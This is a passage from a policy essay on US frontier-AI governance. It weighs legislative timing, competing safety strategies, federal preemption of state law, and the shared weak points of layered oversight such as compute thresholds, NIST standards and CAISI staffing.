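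The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, the factor over 18 months would be about 6, and at twelve months it would be just under 3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI does in real work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he found that estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times the task length OpenAI recorded internally and 41 times Google's figure. A constant gap would not change the factor of 32, because it compares the end of the period with its beginning. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied, and slower growth would reduce the factor.

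Even a factor of 6 is a serious problem for a law's technical parts, because officials would design tests for models that companies would have replaced by the time the rules took effect. It is a much smaller problem for a duty to report accidents, which applies to stronger and weaker models alike. Congress could start such duties at once and reserve the long preparation period for standards and licensing.

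An 18-month wait also carries a political risk. If the president signed such a law after 20 July 2027, its main provisions would take effect under the next president. The new administration would make the first decisions about how to apply them, before any company had got used to complying. An executive order could cover the 18 months, but the next president could revoke it on taking office.

### What published AI strategies expect of government

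In published plans for AI safety, voluntary and executive measures are mostly first steps. Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and slower development at the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily, and he hopes to formalize them over time. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

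Lifland would start with a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This strategy depends far more on American promises than Amodei's does. A president could order the pause quickly if a statute authorized it, but Chinese leaders who had watched other American commitments end would have to trust the agreement.

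Advocacy groups have concentrated on binding domestic law. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition welcomed companies' voluntary steps toward transparency but argued that these went only as far as the companies allowed. It asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs makes a similar argument for the SAFE AI Act, saying that public safety should never depend on "a company's promise".

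Executive orders play a modest part in these plans. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles to guide both legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' proposal does the most to work within an order. It aims to improve the testing under Order 14409, and that improvement can be worthwhile even if the order lasts only two more years.

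The sharpest disagreement about legislation is over whether federal law should override state law. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, responds to Cantwell that it must, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance unless Congress changed it. Londono is concerned with compliance costs when every law works, so Bullock's position makes more sense for a planner who expects some laws to fail.

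### Layers with the same weak point

A natural response to fragile commitments is to combine them. A president starts with an order, Congress follows with a statute, and state laws and company practices provide protection in the meantime. But the statute may not pass on time. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators were divided over the bill most likely to pass in 2026. The bill had not become law by early December. The state laws and company practices therefore have to be good enough to last for years.

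Suppose a federal order has a 35% chance of failing, a state law 20% and a company practice 30%. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 2%. If there is also a 20% chance of a single event that would disable all three, that figure rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02, or about 22%. With these invented numbers, finding and removing the shared weakness would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard.

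The clearest shared weakness is that a federal law could override state laws and then go unenforced. If Congress had passed the July FRONTIER Act and a later administration had neglected it, developers might have faced less oversight than before. Congress could reduce this danger by having duties under state law return whenever the federal office stopped licensing auditors or collecting reports.

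Because state and federal duties share the 10^26 threshold, a capable model trained with fewer operations could escape both at once. International plans have a similar problem. As backslashN describes it, Plan A, one of the deals Lifland recommends, depends on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If clusters smaller than those monitored are enough to train one, inspectors could miss a secret project. The EU's lower threshold gives some protection, but only for models that companies offer in Europe.

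State laws can also depend on federal work. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that developers must show that their safety frameworks align with national and international standards, and must review the frameworks every year. NIST writes many of the national standards, under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. If NIST weakened its guidance or let it go out of date, California frameworks could become weaker or outdated too, without any change in California law. The reference to international standards partly protects against this.

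Staffing is a less visible weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that a proposed federal framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An administration could defeat that requirement by leaving jobs at CAISI unfilled. The institute considered liability for severe harm the backstop that would give the other duties force. Courts can apply liability without CAISI, so it could still work if CAISI had no staff, but only after the harm had happened.

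The same few developers grant access to CAISI, admit private evaluators and sign the White House's accords, so company practices are less independent of Washington than they look. A price war or a race to release a new model could weaken all of these promises at the same time, even without a change of president. State laws that require published frameworks and protect whistleblowers guard against that danger better than another voluntary pledge would, because a company cannot withdraw from them when they become expensive.
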